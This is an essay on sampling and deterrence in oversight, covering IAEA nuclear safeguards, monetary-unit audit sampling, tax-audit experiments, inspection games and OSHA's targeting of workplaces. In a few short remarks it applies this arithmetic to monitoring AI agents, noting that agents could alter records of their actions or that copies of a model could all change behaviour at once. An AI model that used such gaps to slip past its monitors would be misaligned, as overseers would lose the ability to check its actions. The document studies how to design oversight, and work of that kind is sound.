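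When d, the number of faults that would be intolerable in a population of N, is fairly large, the sample needed for 95 percent confidence is about 3N/d. If d grows as N^c, the sample grows as N^(1−c). The sample therefore stays about the same size if d grows in proportion to the population, and grows in proportion to the population if d is fixed. Between these extremes, if d grows with the square root of the population, so does the sample. Two people may therefore disagree about whether oversight must grow with the number of AI agents only because they disagree about how many failures the world can absorb.

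A state could also take a little plutonium from many containers. If it took a tenth from each, it would have to tamper with 100 of them, and inspectors would need to check only about 30 of 1,000 to come across one. But detecting a 10 percent shortfall takes a more precise measurement than detecting an empty container. Inspectors therefore calculate a separate sample size for each kind of measurement.

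A state can more easily avoid detection when its containers hold uneven amounts. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) point out in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* that the agency's method assumes every item in a group holds the same amount. If the containers averaged 0.8 kilograms but five of them held 1.6, a state could empty just those five. The same 259 checks would then catch it 78 percent of the time instead of 95.

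### A growing stockpile and a tight budget

By this rule, the IAEA's work should grow with the number of items it safeguards. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards rose by 24 percent between 2010 and 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, and the IAEA reported that it was still rising in 2024. Yet the number of inspections and other field checks has hardly changed. The agency carried out 2,843 in 2017, 3,011 in 2018 and just over 3,000 in 2024, at more than 1,300 sites. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

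Money is one reason. In the 1980s, a group of large Western contributors began to press UN bodies to accept "zero real growth", meaning budgets that rise no faster than prices (The Korea Times, *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, 2026). More recently, members have been slow to pay what they owe. The EU complained that €124.2 million of the contributions due for 2025, nearly a third of the regular budget, was still outstanding. In a separate statement on the draft 2027 budget, the EU said safeguards would probably need more money because the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities kept growing.

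The IAEA has coped partly by deciding which material matters most. For each state, its analysts work out how the state could obtain material for a weapon and how long each route would take. Routes that take two years or less, or that involve plutonium or highly enriched uranium, get more frequent and intensive checks. By June 2025 the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, according to its report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). In almost all of them, the expected number of field checks stayed the same or fell.

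Inspectors also rely heavily on equipment. Once they have measured a container and sealed it, they can check the seal later instead of measuring the contents again. Xinhua reports that in 2025 the agency verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras. At five facilities, the agency has installed laser curtains that detect anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask separately. Faster inspection only shortens the work on each cask, but with a curtain, effort depends more on the number of entrances than on the number of casks. A hall of 500 casks therefore need not take five times as much effort to watch as a hall of 100.

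The IAEA has also begun using software to review surveillance pictures. By mid-2025 it had authorised the software at seven Canadian facilities, and it reports that this saves inspectors substantial time. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, argues that plant designers can also reduce the burden of inspection, and avoid costly changes later, by planning for safeguards before construction.

In mid-2025, the safeguards department had about 55,600 pieces of equipment and software, which had cost more than €259 million. It expects that from the late 2020s, replacing them will cost more than it has historically received for that purpose.

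A flat number of field checks is weak evidence that safeguards can stay small as stockpiles grow. One visit may cover more containers than before, and cameras record between visits. But the agency designed its new method to fit within existing resources, so the number of checks would probably have stayed flat whether or not it was enough. We cannot tell from the public totals whether the chance of catching a diversion has held steady.

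### Sampling money instead of transactions

Financial auditors look for material misstatements rather than every error. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold at about 5 percent of a company's pre-tax profit. Auditors also use judgement, because a much smaller false entry can matter if it turns a loss into a profit.

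Auditors use monetary-unit sampling to convert such a threshold into a number of checks. They treat every dollar in an account as a separate item, pick dollars at random and examine the invoice each one belongs to. A $50,000 invoice is therefore 100 times as likely to be picked as a $500 one, which focuses the auditors' effort where more money is at stake.

Suppose customers owe a company $100 million according to its books, and the auditor wants a 95 percent chance of noticing if $2 million of this is false. That is 2 percent of the dollars, so the formula for finding at least one bad item gives about 150 draws, or one for every $667,000. If the auditor picks dollars at that interval from a random starting point, any invoice above $667,000 is certain to be selected. Splitting the false $2 million into 4,000 invoices of $500 each would not help a fraudster much, because the chance of detection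 would still be about 95 percent.

The auditor also has to estimate how wrong the whole account is. If an invoice recorded at $1,000 is really worth $600, the auditor treats that draw as 40 percent wrong. Each draw stands for $667,000, so the auditor estimates an overstatement of about $267,000 from this one, then adds an allowance for sampling error.

The required sample size does not depend on the number of invoices. If a client twice as large has a threshold twice as high, 150 draws are still enough, which helps explain why audit hours grow more slowly than clients do. Auditors can sometimes reduce the number of checks further by sampling in two stages. A standard from ISO (2022), the international standards body, sets out two-stage plans for uses that include financial auditing, with sample sizes that keep the expected number of checks low. These plans allow an especially quick decision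 when the records are very good or very bad.

The saving depends on accepting larger errors at larger companies. The same 150 draws would have only a 26 percent chance of catching a $200,000 fraud in the $100 million account. Those odds may be reasonable for investors who want to know whether the company is sound, but they are little help to a supplier who has lost the $200,000.

The method also works poorly for items missing from the books. A debt that the company never recorded has no dollars in the account, so the sample can't include it. Auditors search for unrecorded debts separately, for example by looking at bills the company paid after year-end.

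Using the same approach on AI agents would require assigning a value to each action before checking it. A company could start with what the agent has permission to touch, and check actions on payment systems far more often than edits to a draft. But an action whose importance nobody had recognised would get little attention, much like the unrecorded debt.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

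All these calculations assume that the examiner draws items at random from everything that matters. Randomness protects the examiner even against an opponent who knows the size of the sample, because no hiding place is better than another. The examiner loses this protection if the opponent can predict the draw or choose which files to hand over.

Some items may be missing from the list. In mid-2025, 13 states still had an old form of agreement that does not require them to give the IAEA an initial report on all their nuclear material and that prevents the agency from exercising its right to verify. The agency says it can no longer draw a conclusion about these states. To look for undeclared sites, it relies on other evidence, such as satellite images and traces of nuclear material in environmental samples.

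Inspectors may also lose access to items they know about. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, and in July 2025 it reminded Iran that a check of the country's stock was overdue (IAEA, 2025). All field verification in Iran stopped in February 2026, according to a statement to the agency's board that June (IAEA, 2026). When inspectors cannot reach material, the sample size n is zero, and inspection has no chance of finding anything.

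A sample also describes only the period it comes from, and copies of one AI model might all start behaving differently the next day.

The formulas also hold only if the examiner recognises every fault they see. If the examiner recognises a fault with probability q, the chance of catching at least one in n checks, at a fault rate of p, becomes 1 − (1−pq)^n. With a 1 percent fault rate and an examiner who notices half the faults, 299 checks give a 78 percent chance of catching one, and it takes 598 to get back to 95 percent. More checking can make up for a careless examiner here, but not when there is only one bad item, because an examiner who recognises 90 percent of faults will miss that item at least one time in ten, even after looking at everything.

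Whether an inspector recognizes a defect depends on the instrument as well as the person. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) describes two devices that produce images of the faint light used reactor fuel gives off under water. The IAEA has approved both for gross-defect checks, which confirm that used fuel is there at all. Finding that someone has removed only part of the fuel is harder, and the agency has since authorised a robotic viewing device for that purpose.

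Finally, the evidence has to be genuine. If an examiner accepts forgeries as proof, as the auditors of the German payments company Wirecard did, a larger sample only produces more false reassurance. The IAEA takes its own measurements and attaches its own seals so that it does not have to rely on the operator's records. A company overseeing AI agents would similarly need records of their actions that the agents could not alter.

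## Does a small chance of being audited keep people honest?

Auditors sample invoices to find errors that people have already made. The threat of an audit can also prevent errors, which is far more useful to a small oversight body. The IRS examines only about 0.3 percent of individual returns, so its auditors influence most taxpayers mainly through deterrence, in which the expectation of being caught and punished prevents violations.

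### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker set out the theory in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), and Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied it to taxes in *Income Tax Evasion* (1972). Suppose someone can gain g by cheating. With detection probability p, an overseer catches them, takes back the g and charges a fine F. Cheating is then worth (1−p)g − pF on average. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about this average, complies if it is zero or less, which is the same as:

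p(g + F) ≥ g

If the gain is $100 and the detection probability is 10 percent, the fine must be at least $900. If the population grows tenfold and the number of audits stays the same, the detection probability falls to 1 percent and the fine has to rise to $9,900. In principle, an oversight body could keep the same staff however large the population became, as long as fines grew slightly faster than the population. Becker saw this as attractive because a large fine costs the state little more to collect than a small one, while catching more offenders takes more police and inspectors.

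In Allingham and Sandmo's model, a taxpayer chooses how much income to hide. The taxpayer owes tax at rate t on declared income and pays a higher rate s on any hidden income that an auditor finds. If p is the probability of detection, hiding some income raises the taxpayer's expected income whenever p × s is less than t. With a tax rate of 30 percent and a rate of 60 percent on discovered income, this holds for any detection probability below one half. Risk-averse people hide less than others, but even they hide some income under this condition, because a small enough gamble carries almost no risk.

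The IRS estimates that US taxpayers pay about 85 percent of what they owe voluntarily and on time, far more than this reasoning predicts. The civil penalty for tax fraud is 75 percent of the tax evaded, so the condition holds only if the chance of detection is at least 1/1.75, or 57 percent. For a trick that auditors catch 0.15 percent of the time, the fine would have to be about 666 times the gain. Prison adds to the deterrent, but the IRS completes few criminal investigations.

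### Why fines cannot rise without limit

A person with $5,000 cannot pay a fine of $9,900. Raising the fine above what they own doesn't deter them further, so if they could gain $100 by cheating, the chance of detection must be at least 100/5,100, or about 2 percent, to deter them. Fines on companies are limited too, because companies can go bankrupt and their owners usually lose only what they invested. Prison can deter people who have no money, but it is expensive, and a person's lifespan limits how much of a sentence they can serve.

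Auditors also make mistakes. A fine large enough to deter people at a 1 percent detection probability would ruin some honest people who had misread a form. Judges who foresee this may become reluctant to convict, which lowers the chance of punishment again. Heavy fines for small violations also remove the reason to stop at a small one, since someone who already faces ruin for hiding $100 might as well hide $10,000. And the more the accused stand to lose, the more they will spend on lawyers, concealment or bribes. (Whether any penalty can deter an AI system is a separate question.)

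### The inspection game

The deterrence condition takes the detection probability as given, but inspectors decide how often to inspect, and they may respond to how people behave. Game theorists model this as the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to violate a rule and the other decides whether to inspect. Neither sees the other's choice first.

If the inspector always inspects, the party being inspected is better off complying. But if that party always complies, inspecting wastes money, so the inspector would rather stop. Once inspections stop, violating becomes worthwhile again, and then so does inspecting. Because no pair of fixed choices is stable, the only equilibrium is for both players to randomize, each with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between their two options.

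Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give the equilibrium probabilities. Let c be the cost of an inspection and λ the chance that an inspection recognizes a violation. Then:

chance of inspection = g / λ(g + F)

chance of violation = c / λ(g + F)

The first line is the deterrence condition with an equals sign, because the chance of inspection multiplied by λ is the detection probability. In the second line, the rate of violation depends on what an inspection costs the inspector, because violations have to be just common enough to make inspecting worthwhile.

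In this version the inspector keeps the fine. A heavier fine makes each catch more valuable, so inspecting is worthwhile even with fewer violations, and both inspection and violation become rarer. Kolokoltsov and colleagues report that the political scientist George Tsebelis concluded instead that a heavier penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often people break it.

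Tsebelis's result follows if the inspector gains nothing from the fine and cares only about preventing the loss g. The chance of violation is then c/(λg), which does not depend on the fine F. The table assumes a gain of $100, an inspection cost of $10, and inspections that catch every violation.

| Fine | Chance of inspection | Chance of violation if the inspector keeps the fine | Chance of violation if not |
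|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| $1,900 | 5% | 0.5% | 10% |

In the last column, the higher fine deters people at first, so the inspector finds fewer violations and halves the number of inspections. People then go back to violating as often as before. An agency that must carry out a fixed number of audits would not cut back this way, so heavier fines should still deter violations there. But a legislature that cuts an agency's budget because violations have become rare is acting like the inspector in Tsebelis's game.

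An inspector can do better by committing in advance to a random schedule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) models an inspector who has a few inspections to spread over a longer series of periods, where the person being inspected can see each visit. With the right random schedule, that person obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain.

If there is one inspection in twelve months, and the penalty is as large as the gain from a single violation, von Stengel's formula gives each of the first eleven months a 1 in 13 chance of the visit and the last month a 2 in 13 chance. The inspected person behaves because cheating now is no better than waiting for the visit and cheating afterwards. After the visit, nothing deters them from cheating for the rest of the year. An overseer can avoid this by drawing lots afresh every month, so that a recent visit doesn't make another less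 likely, but then it can't know in advance how many inspections the year will require.

The inspector's budget becomes important when the population is large. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) models one inspector who spreads limited resources evenly over many people. Each extra dollar raises the probability of detection by less than the one before. The inspector's optimal spending rises with the average level of crime until it reaches the budget limit. Beyond that point, enforcement can't increase with crime, so the fixed budget no longer restrains further crime.

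The large-population version by Kolokoltsov and colleagues doesn't require people to know an equilibrium formula or even their chance of being inspected, which few people do. Instead, they occasionally compare themselves with others and copy whoever is doing better. Cheating then spreads whenever its average payoff is higher than that of honesty, which is the same threshold as before. This spread takes time, so a cut in inspections might not affect behaviour for years.

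### Telling people that an audit is coming

In January 1995, Minnesota's tax department wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers to say that it would closely examine the state and federal returns they were about to file, and might examine earlier years if it found irregularities. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) compared the change in their income and tax since the previous year with the change among about 3,450 similar people who received no letter.

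Among people with incomes of up to $100,000 (97 percent of taxpayers), the group that received the letter paid $87 more state tax relative to the control group, an increase of about 6 percent. But the department had deliberately included extra people with very low incomes and people with businesses. After correcting for this, Coleman put the difference at $41, with a standard error of $24, so it could easily be due to chance. The balance people still owed when they filed was a steadier measure, because it took account of tax withheld or paid during the year. It showed a difference of $51, with a standard error of $18.

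The letter had the most effect on people with more opportunity to hide income. Taxpayers with business or farm income who also made quarterly payments of estimated tax paid $186 more, or nearly 10 percent, while the others paid $36 more. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 2001) analysed the same experiment and found no statistically significant effect on people without such income or payments.

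Surprisingly, the tax declared by people with incomes above $100,000 fell sharply relative to the control group, according to Blumenthal and colleagues. Coleman is more cautious because a few huge swings in income make this group's averages unreliable, but a test less sensitive to extreme values also pointed to a modest fall. Perhaps wealthy people and their accountants treat an audit as a negotiation, and open with a low figure when they know one is coming.

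The letter promised near-certain examination, but the rise was only about 6 percent, perhaps because most filers had little to correct, far less than the Indonesian road builders. IRS audits of the period suggested that filers voluntarily paid 93 percent of the income tax they owed.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with government money. After the money was awarded but before building started, officials in a random selection of villages learned that the central government's audit agency would definitely audit their project. The usual chance was about 4 percent. When the roads were finished, engineers dug core samples to estimate how much material was in them, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimates with what the villages claimed to have spent. He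 also had test roads built to allow for materials that builders lose without anyone stealing them.

Announcing that an audit was certain reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Missing spending averaged 24 percent across all the villages, which implies roughly 28 percent in villages without the announcement and 20 percent in those with it. Going from almost no audit coverage to full coverage therefore eliminated less than a third of the missing money.

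Since every project was audited, the shortfall must come from failures to recognise and punish wrongdoing. Olken found that the auditors mostly reported procedural faults and seldom had proof of theft. Prosecutions were rare, so the main penalty was embarrassment when auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting. Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some switched to a form of favouritism that the auditors were less likely to pursue.

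Olken also tried getting villagers to watch the officials. Invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending raised attendance by about 40 percent but had little effect on the total amount of money missing. The invitations reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason to check, but not missing materials, which made up most of the cost.

In Brazil, a smaller increase in audit risk appeared to have a larger effect. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, studied a randomized programme in which the federal audit agency temporarily raised some municipalities' annual risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. The share of local purchasing processes with irregularities fell by about 17 percentage points, but they found no evidence that local health services improved. The share of purchases with irregularities is not comparable with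 the share of money missing, but purchasing rules may be easier to enforce because breaking them leaves paperwork.

### After the auditors have left

An audit can also change how people behave in later years. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Auditors thoroughly examined a random half and left the other half alone. The following year, the tax agency sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

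In the working-paper version, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) report that an audit substantially raised people's self-reported income the next year. They conclude that people who had been audited revised their estimate of the chance of being caught. The letters also raised reported income, and did so more when they stated a higher chance of an audit. These results fit the deterrence theory well, since people appear to respond to the size of the risk as well as to the idea of an audit.

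Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, used random audits of more than 53,000 British taxpayers' returns to track what they reported in later years. After an audit, people reported more tax for at least five years, though the effect gradually shrank. The extra tax over those years came to about one and a half times what the audits recovered. All of the increase came from people whose returns had contained errors.

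People may report more income after an audit for reasons other than fear. Advani and colleagues argue that the tax agency learns from an audit what someone earns, which makes it harder for that person to report much less the next year. Consistent with this, the effect faded faster for kinds of income that vary more from year to year, where an old figure is less useful. If this is right, an audit's later benefit would be short-lived for anyone whose circumstances change quickly.

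A poor audit may make people less honest. In *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm ran a laboratory experiment that varied how much undeclared income an audit uncovered. Effective audits made participants more compliant afterwards, while ineffective ones made them less compliant. Participants whose undeclared income was missed presumably learned not to fear audits. An agency that maintains its coverage by making each audit more superficial could therefore weaken deterrence, although laboratory participants risk much less than real taxpayers.

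Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities for audit by lottery. The main study covers 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* from IDP, a Brazilian teaching and research institute. Some municipalities were audited more than once, so officials could not count on an audit being their last. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and raised the chance of later legal action by 20 percent.

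In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim examined the effect of the same audits on Brazil's municipal bureaucrats rather than its politicians. The only short-run improvement they found was in management practices, and it lasted four years and occurred only in highly corrupt municipalities. This surprised them, because the audits help remove corrupt politicians from office and bureaucrats could also face severe penalties. The auditors don't seem to be at fault, since they are recruited on merit, visit for only two weeks, and show no sign of manipulating their reports. Severe penalties may have little effect on people who think someone else will be punished.

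Random inspections have also made workplaces safer. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety agency inspected at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26 percent.

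This is good evidence that inspections reduce injuries, but not that the threat of inspection does. The comparison workplaces faced the same risk of inspection beforehand, so any effect of that threat cancels out. An inspector may also reduce injuries by pointing out a dangerous machine to a manager who never meant to break a rule. Only workplaces that are inspected get that help, while the threat of inspection might also affect those that aren't.

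### Why do so many people comply?

The puzzle of the American taxpayer also appears in pollution regulation. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington noted that US regulators inspected polluting firms infrequently and seldom fined the violators they found, yet most firms seemed to comply most of the time. He proposed that regulators can put past violators in a group that they inspect more often. Researchers have also proposed explanations that apply to people with no record of violations.

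Overseers often know much more than the audit rate suggests. Under third-party reporting, employers, banks and others tell the tax agency what someone received, so a salary is hard to hide even when audits are rare. If the chance of detection is, say, 90 percent, a fine of about 11 percent of the gain, on top of repaying the gain itself, is enough to make evasion unprofitable on average.

In the Danish audits, income that people reported themselves was only about 5 percent of all income but accounted for 87 percent of the evasion that auditors detected, according to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Detected evasion per krone was therefore more than 100 times as high for self-reported income as for income that third parties reported. Kleven and colleagues conclude that Danes evade little mainly because they are unable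 to, rather than unwilling.

The American pattern is similar. The IRS estimates that people misreport about 1 percent of income that an employer reports and withholds tax from, but 55 percent of income for which the IRS gets little or no information from third parties.

Third-party reporting can also cover many more workers with few extra staff, because the tax agency needs people only for the mismatches that its computers cannot resolve. It can fail when an employer and a worker collude, for example by agreeing on cash wages that neither reports. This is easy in a small business but harder in a firm with thousands of workers, which would have to keep all of them and its bookkeepers quiet.

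But third-party reporting doesn't fully explain why people comply. If people misreport 55 percent of the income that nobody else reports, they still declare the other 45 percent, even though the chance of detection is far below the 57 percent that the deterrence condition requires. And no third party reports a factory's emissions to the regulator the way an employer reports wages to the tax authority.

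Another explanation is that people overestimate the risk. The condition depends on how likely people think detection is, and few of them know the real probability. A newspaper covered the Minnesota letters under the headline "Many upset over letter hinting audit", and Coleman thought the coverage had probably made the threat more credible. If a little publicity can raise the perceived risk for thousands of people, a few audits can deter many of them. But people would have to overestimate the risk enormously for this to be the whole explanation, since the required probability is more than 100 times the actual audit rate.

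Some taxpayers may not weigh the odds of an audit at all. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2023), Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues had letters about taxes sent to more than 20,000 firms in Uruguay. Some letters gave truthful information about audit probabilities and penalties. Firms told about audits paid more, but their responses did not fit Allingham and Sandmo's theory. Bergolo and colleagues suggest that audits frighten firms as a scarecrow frightens birds. Their result conflicts with the Danish finding that people responded more to a higher stated risk. Firms in Uruguay may differ from individuals in Denmark, or people may respond only to large differences in risk.

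The third explanation is that many people are willing to comply even when cheating would pay. Economists call this tax morale. To include it in the theory, let m be the amount of money that would just make up for the discomfort of cheating. A person then complies if:

p(g + F) + m ≥ g

Suppose a person can gain $100 by cheating but has a 1 percent chance of being caught, losing the $100 and paying a $75 fine. The expected penalty is only $1.75, so discomfort about cheating has to outweigh the other $98.25 to keep that person honest. Deterrence can therefore be only a small part of why people who know these odds stay honest.

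Tax morale is hard to measure directly, because it is whatever remains after the other explanations for why people pay. Minnesota's tax department tried to raise it by sending about 20,000 people a letter explaining that their taxes paid for schools, health care and snow removal, and about 20,000 others a letter correcting the belief that most people cheat. According to Coleman, only the letter about cheating raised reported income and tax, and only modestly. He acknowledges that some people may have taken the letters as a hint of an audit, so even this small effect may not have come from morale. The department also offered 3,448 taxpayers extra help by telephone, to see whether better service would encourage honesty, and found no net effect.

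These weak results show that a letter does little to change people's morale. Morale could still matter a great deal, since it may come from a lifetime of habit and upbringing, and one letter may be too little to change it.

Morale may also depend on what other people do. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a model by Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull in which living on state benefits feels less uncomfortable as more people do it. If cheating on taxes works the same way, m shrinks as cheating spreads, and compliance could hold steady for years and then fall quickly. An overseer who relied on morale would get little warning from past compliance rates.

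Each explanation has different implications for a growing population. Third-party reports keep working if the number of honest reporters grows with the population. People overestimate their risk of being audited only until they learn how rare audits are, which may happen sooner if they share their experiences. Willingness to comply depends on who joins the population, and an oversight body has little control over that.

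### What happens when audits become rarer

The experiments mostly raise people's risk of an audit, or audit them, and measure what they do. A tax agency that cuts its audits instead needs to know whether people it has never audited notice the cut and start to cheat. That is much harder to test, because the cut usually affects everyone at once and leaves no comparison group.

The number of US tax audits fell by 40 percent between tax years 2010 and 2014. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023) estimate that the audits the IRS gave up would have brought in more money per dollar spent than its average audit. Using separate random audits, they also estimate that an audit raises a person's later tax payments by at least three times what the audit itself collects. This suggests that most of the money lost by cancelling an audit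 would have come in later years and wouldn't have appeared in the agency's audit results.

This estimate covers only the later behaviour of people whom the IRS would have audited. The total loss could be larger if other people also feel safer, but they may not know that audits have become rarer.

The IRS's overall compliance estimates don't show whether fewer audits have led to more cheating. The agency projected a compliance rate of about 85 percent for 2022, roughly the same as for 2014–16, but it assumed that people still misreported each kind of income at the rates found in its earlier audits. Any increase in cheating since those audits would not appear in the estimates until the agency had examined enough recent returns.

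The same delay applies to the 30 percent drop in new audits of individual returns in fiscal year 2025. Tax receipts that year were the highest on record, but most of the money came from wages and other income that third parties report or employers withhold tax from. People deciding in 2025 how much cash income to declare had little way of knowing that the IRS was opening fewer audits, except from the news or their accountant. Any effect should appear first among the self-employed, and only random audits of their returns, finished a few years later, could measure it well.

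## Where should a fixed number of inspectors look?

Random audits measure cheating well, but most of them examine people who have done nothing wrong. An agency that wants more from the same staff can use risk-based targeting, which means choosing whom to examine by predicting how likely they are to break the rules or how much harm a violation would do. The prediction may come from an inspector's experience, a rule about past records or a statistical model.

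Suppose inspectors oversee 1,000 firms and can visit 100 a year. A model marks 100 firms as risky, and 40 of these are breaking a safety rule through carelessness. If the inspectors visit all the risky firms, they find 40 violations. If they instead pick 100 firms at random from all 1,000, they reach about ten risky firms and find about four violations, a tenth as many.

### What targeting gives up

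The other 900 firms never get a visit, and they may eventually notice. Suppose 300 of them would break the rule deliberately if it were profitable. Each would gain $1,000 by doing so, and if caught would have to repay the gain and pay a $49,000 fine. By the deterrence condition, they comply if the chance of detection is at least 2 percent. Suppose also that a visit uncovers any violation at the firm, and that a careless firm then corrects it.

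| How inspectors use 100 visits | Careless violations left | Deliberate violations left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to risky firms | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| All by lot | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| 82 to risky firms, 18 by lot among the rest | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Eighteen visits are just enough to give each of the 900 firms a 2 percent chance of inspection, and the other 82 visits catch about 33 of the 40 careless violations.

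With a fine of $9,000, the mix does no better than a pure lottery. The 900 firms would need a 10 percent risk of a visit, which takes 90 visits and leaves only ten for the risky firms. Secrecy can also replace the lottery for as long as it lasts. If the 300 firms never found out that they were exempt, targeting alone would leave no violations.

If inspectors visit only the risky firms, the model also gets no new data on the other 900, so a new kind of violation could spread among them for years while the model appeared to work perfectly. If 5 percent of those 900 firms were committing it, 18 random visits a year would have about a 60 percent chance of finding a case in the first year and an 84 percent chance within two.

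If the population grew, inspectors would still notice such a problem with the same 18 visits, but they would need proportionally more visits to keep every firm's risk at 2 percent.

A lottery can also give some targets a higher chance of inspection than others. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) models an insider, such as a hospital employee who snoops in patients' files, and an auditor with too few staff to check everything. The auditor commits to the odds of checking each file, and the insider then picks the file that offers the most gain given those odds.

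For example, suppose a celebrity's file is worth $900 to the snooper and an ordinary patient's $300. The auditor can check only one of the two, and if the snooper picks that file, he gains nothing and loses $300. If she always checks the celebrity's file, he takes the other and gains $300. If she tosses a coin to decide, he takes the celebrity's file and gains $300 on average. But if she checks the celebrity's file two times in three, he gains only $100 on average from either file. The calculation assumes that she knows what each file is worth to him, which may be harder to estimate than the odds.

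### Choosing which workplaces to inspect

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of the roughly 8 million workplaces they are responsible for. From 1999 to 2014, an OSHA programme collected injury records from 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and about 7,000 more on a secondary one. Most local offices could not visit every workplace on their list, so they used software to choose workplaces from it at random.

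Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this lottery to compare workplaces that had equally bad records, some selected for inspection and others not. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent. They valued this reduction at about $125,000, or 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

They then estimated how many injuries the same number of inspections would have prevented at other workplaces. *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (Conversable Economist, 2024) quotes the results. Inspecting the workplaces with the most injuries over several past years would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries as the actual programme did. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have prevented 2.1 times as many, and choosing those where a model predicted that an inspection would prevent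 the most injuries would have prevented 2.2 times as many.

Most of the gain therefore needs no machine learning. The programme ranked workplaces by a single year's injury rate from two years earlier, which can reflect one unlucky accident. A longer record better shows which workplaces are persistently dangerous. Part of the gain may come from ranking workplaces by their number of injuries instead of their injuries per worker, since that would tend to send inspectors to larger workplaces, where one visit protects more people.

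The best workplace to inspect is the one where a visit would prevent the most injuries, which may not be the most dangerous one. A visit that cuts 20 expected injuries by 5 percent prevents one, while a visit that cuts 12 by 25 percent prevents three. In OSHA's case, choosing by injuries prevented rather than by danger made little difference (2.1 against 2.2), but the choice of measure can matter when an agency counts the wrong thing. Conversable Economist suggests that the IRS audits many low-income claimants of a tax credit because their errors are easy to prove. If one of ten audits of very rich people recovered $500,000 and the other nine found nothing, the agency would bring in a lot of money despite a low success rate.

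The OSHA figures are uncertain, partly because nobody has tried the alternative rules, although models built only from 2001–2006 records chose among later workplaces about as well as models built from all the data. The effect of the inspections themselves is also uncertain. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by the study's funder, reports that the analysis planned in advance found only a 4 percent fall in injuries at inspected workplaces, which narrowly missed statistical significance. That analysis covered a shorter period and did not account for comparison workplaces that OSHA inspected later.

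Crossing the line onto the primary list raised a workplace's chance of inspection that year or the next by 31 percentage points, so employers near the line had a reason to report fewer injuries. Johnson and colleagues found no cluster of workplaces just below the line, as there might have been if employers had learned the rule and avoided it. The line was hard to aim for because it usually moved each year and depended on old records. OSHA also audited a random sample of the injury reports, fined employers for inaccurate ones, and sent inspectors to some workplaces that reported very low rates or no injuries.

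But workplaces that were just above the line and were not inspected had no fewer injuries afterwards than those just below it. OSHA did not tell employers they were on the list until an inspector arrived, which made the rule hard to game but probably also meant that the threat of inspection had no effect.

The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) argues that a list based on reported injuries still leads inspectors to many firms that comply fully, and past others that under-report injuries or run risks that have not yet hurt anyone. The lottery couldn't reach all the workplaces that were missed, because it drew mainly from those already on the lists. The survey used to make the lists covered only hazardous industries and workplaces with at least 40 employees.

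### When inspectors already know where to go

Random inspections may achieve little by themselves. In an experiment reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, and assigned the extra visits at random. The plants' compliance with pollution limits rose only slightly.

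The regulator's own choices of which plants to inspect had been better than random. It visited half the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on random visits than on the visits the regulator chose. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to model the regulator's decisions and estimated that its chosen visits cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

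This result is evidence against relying on random inspections to deter violations. Doubling the risk of a visit barely changed the plants' behavior, perhaps because visits to moderate polluters seldom led to costly penalties. In the example of the 1,000 firms, 18 random visits were enough only because each could end in a $49,000 fine.

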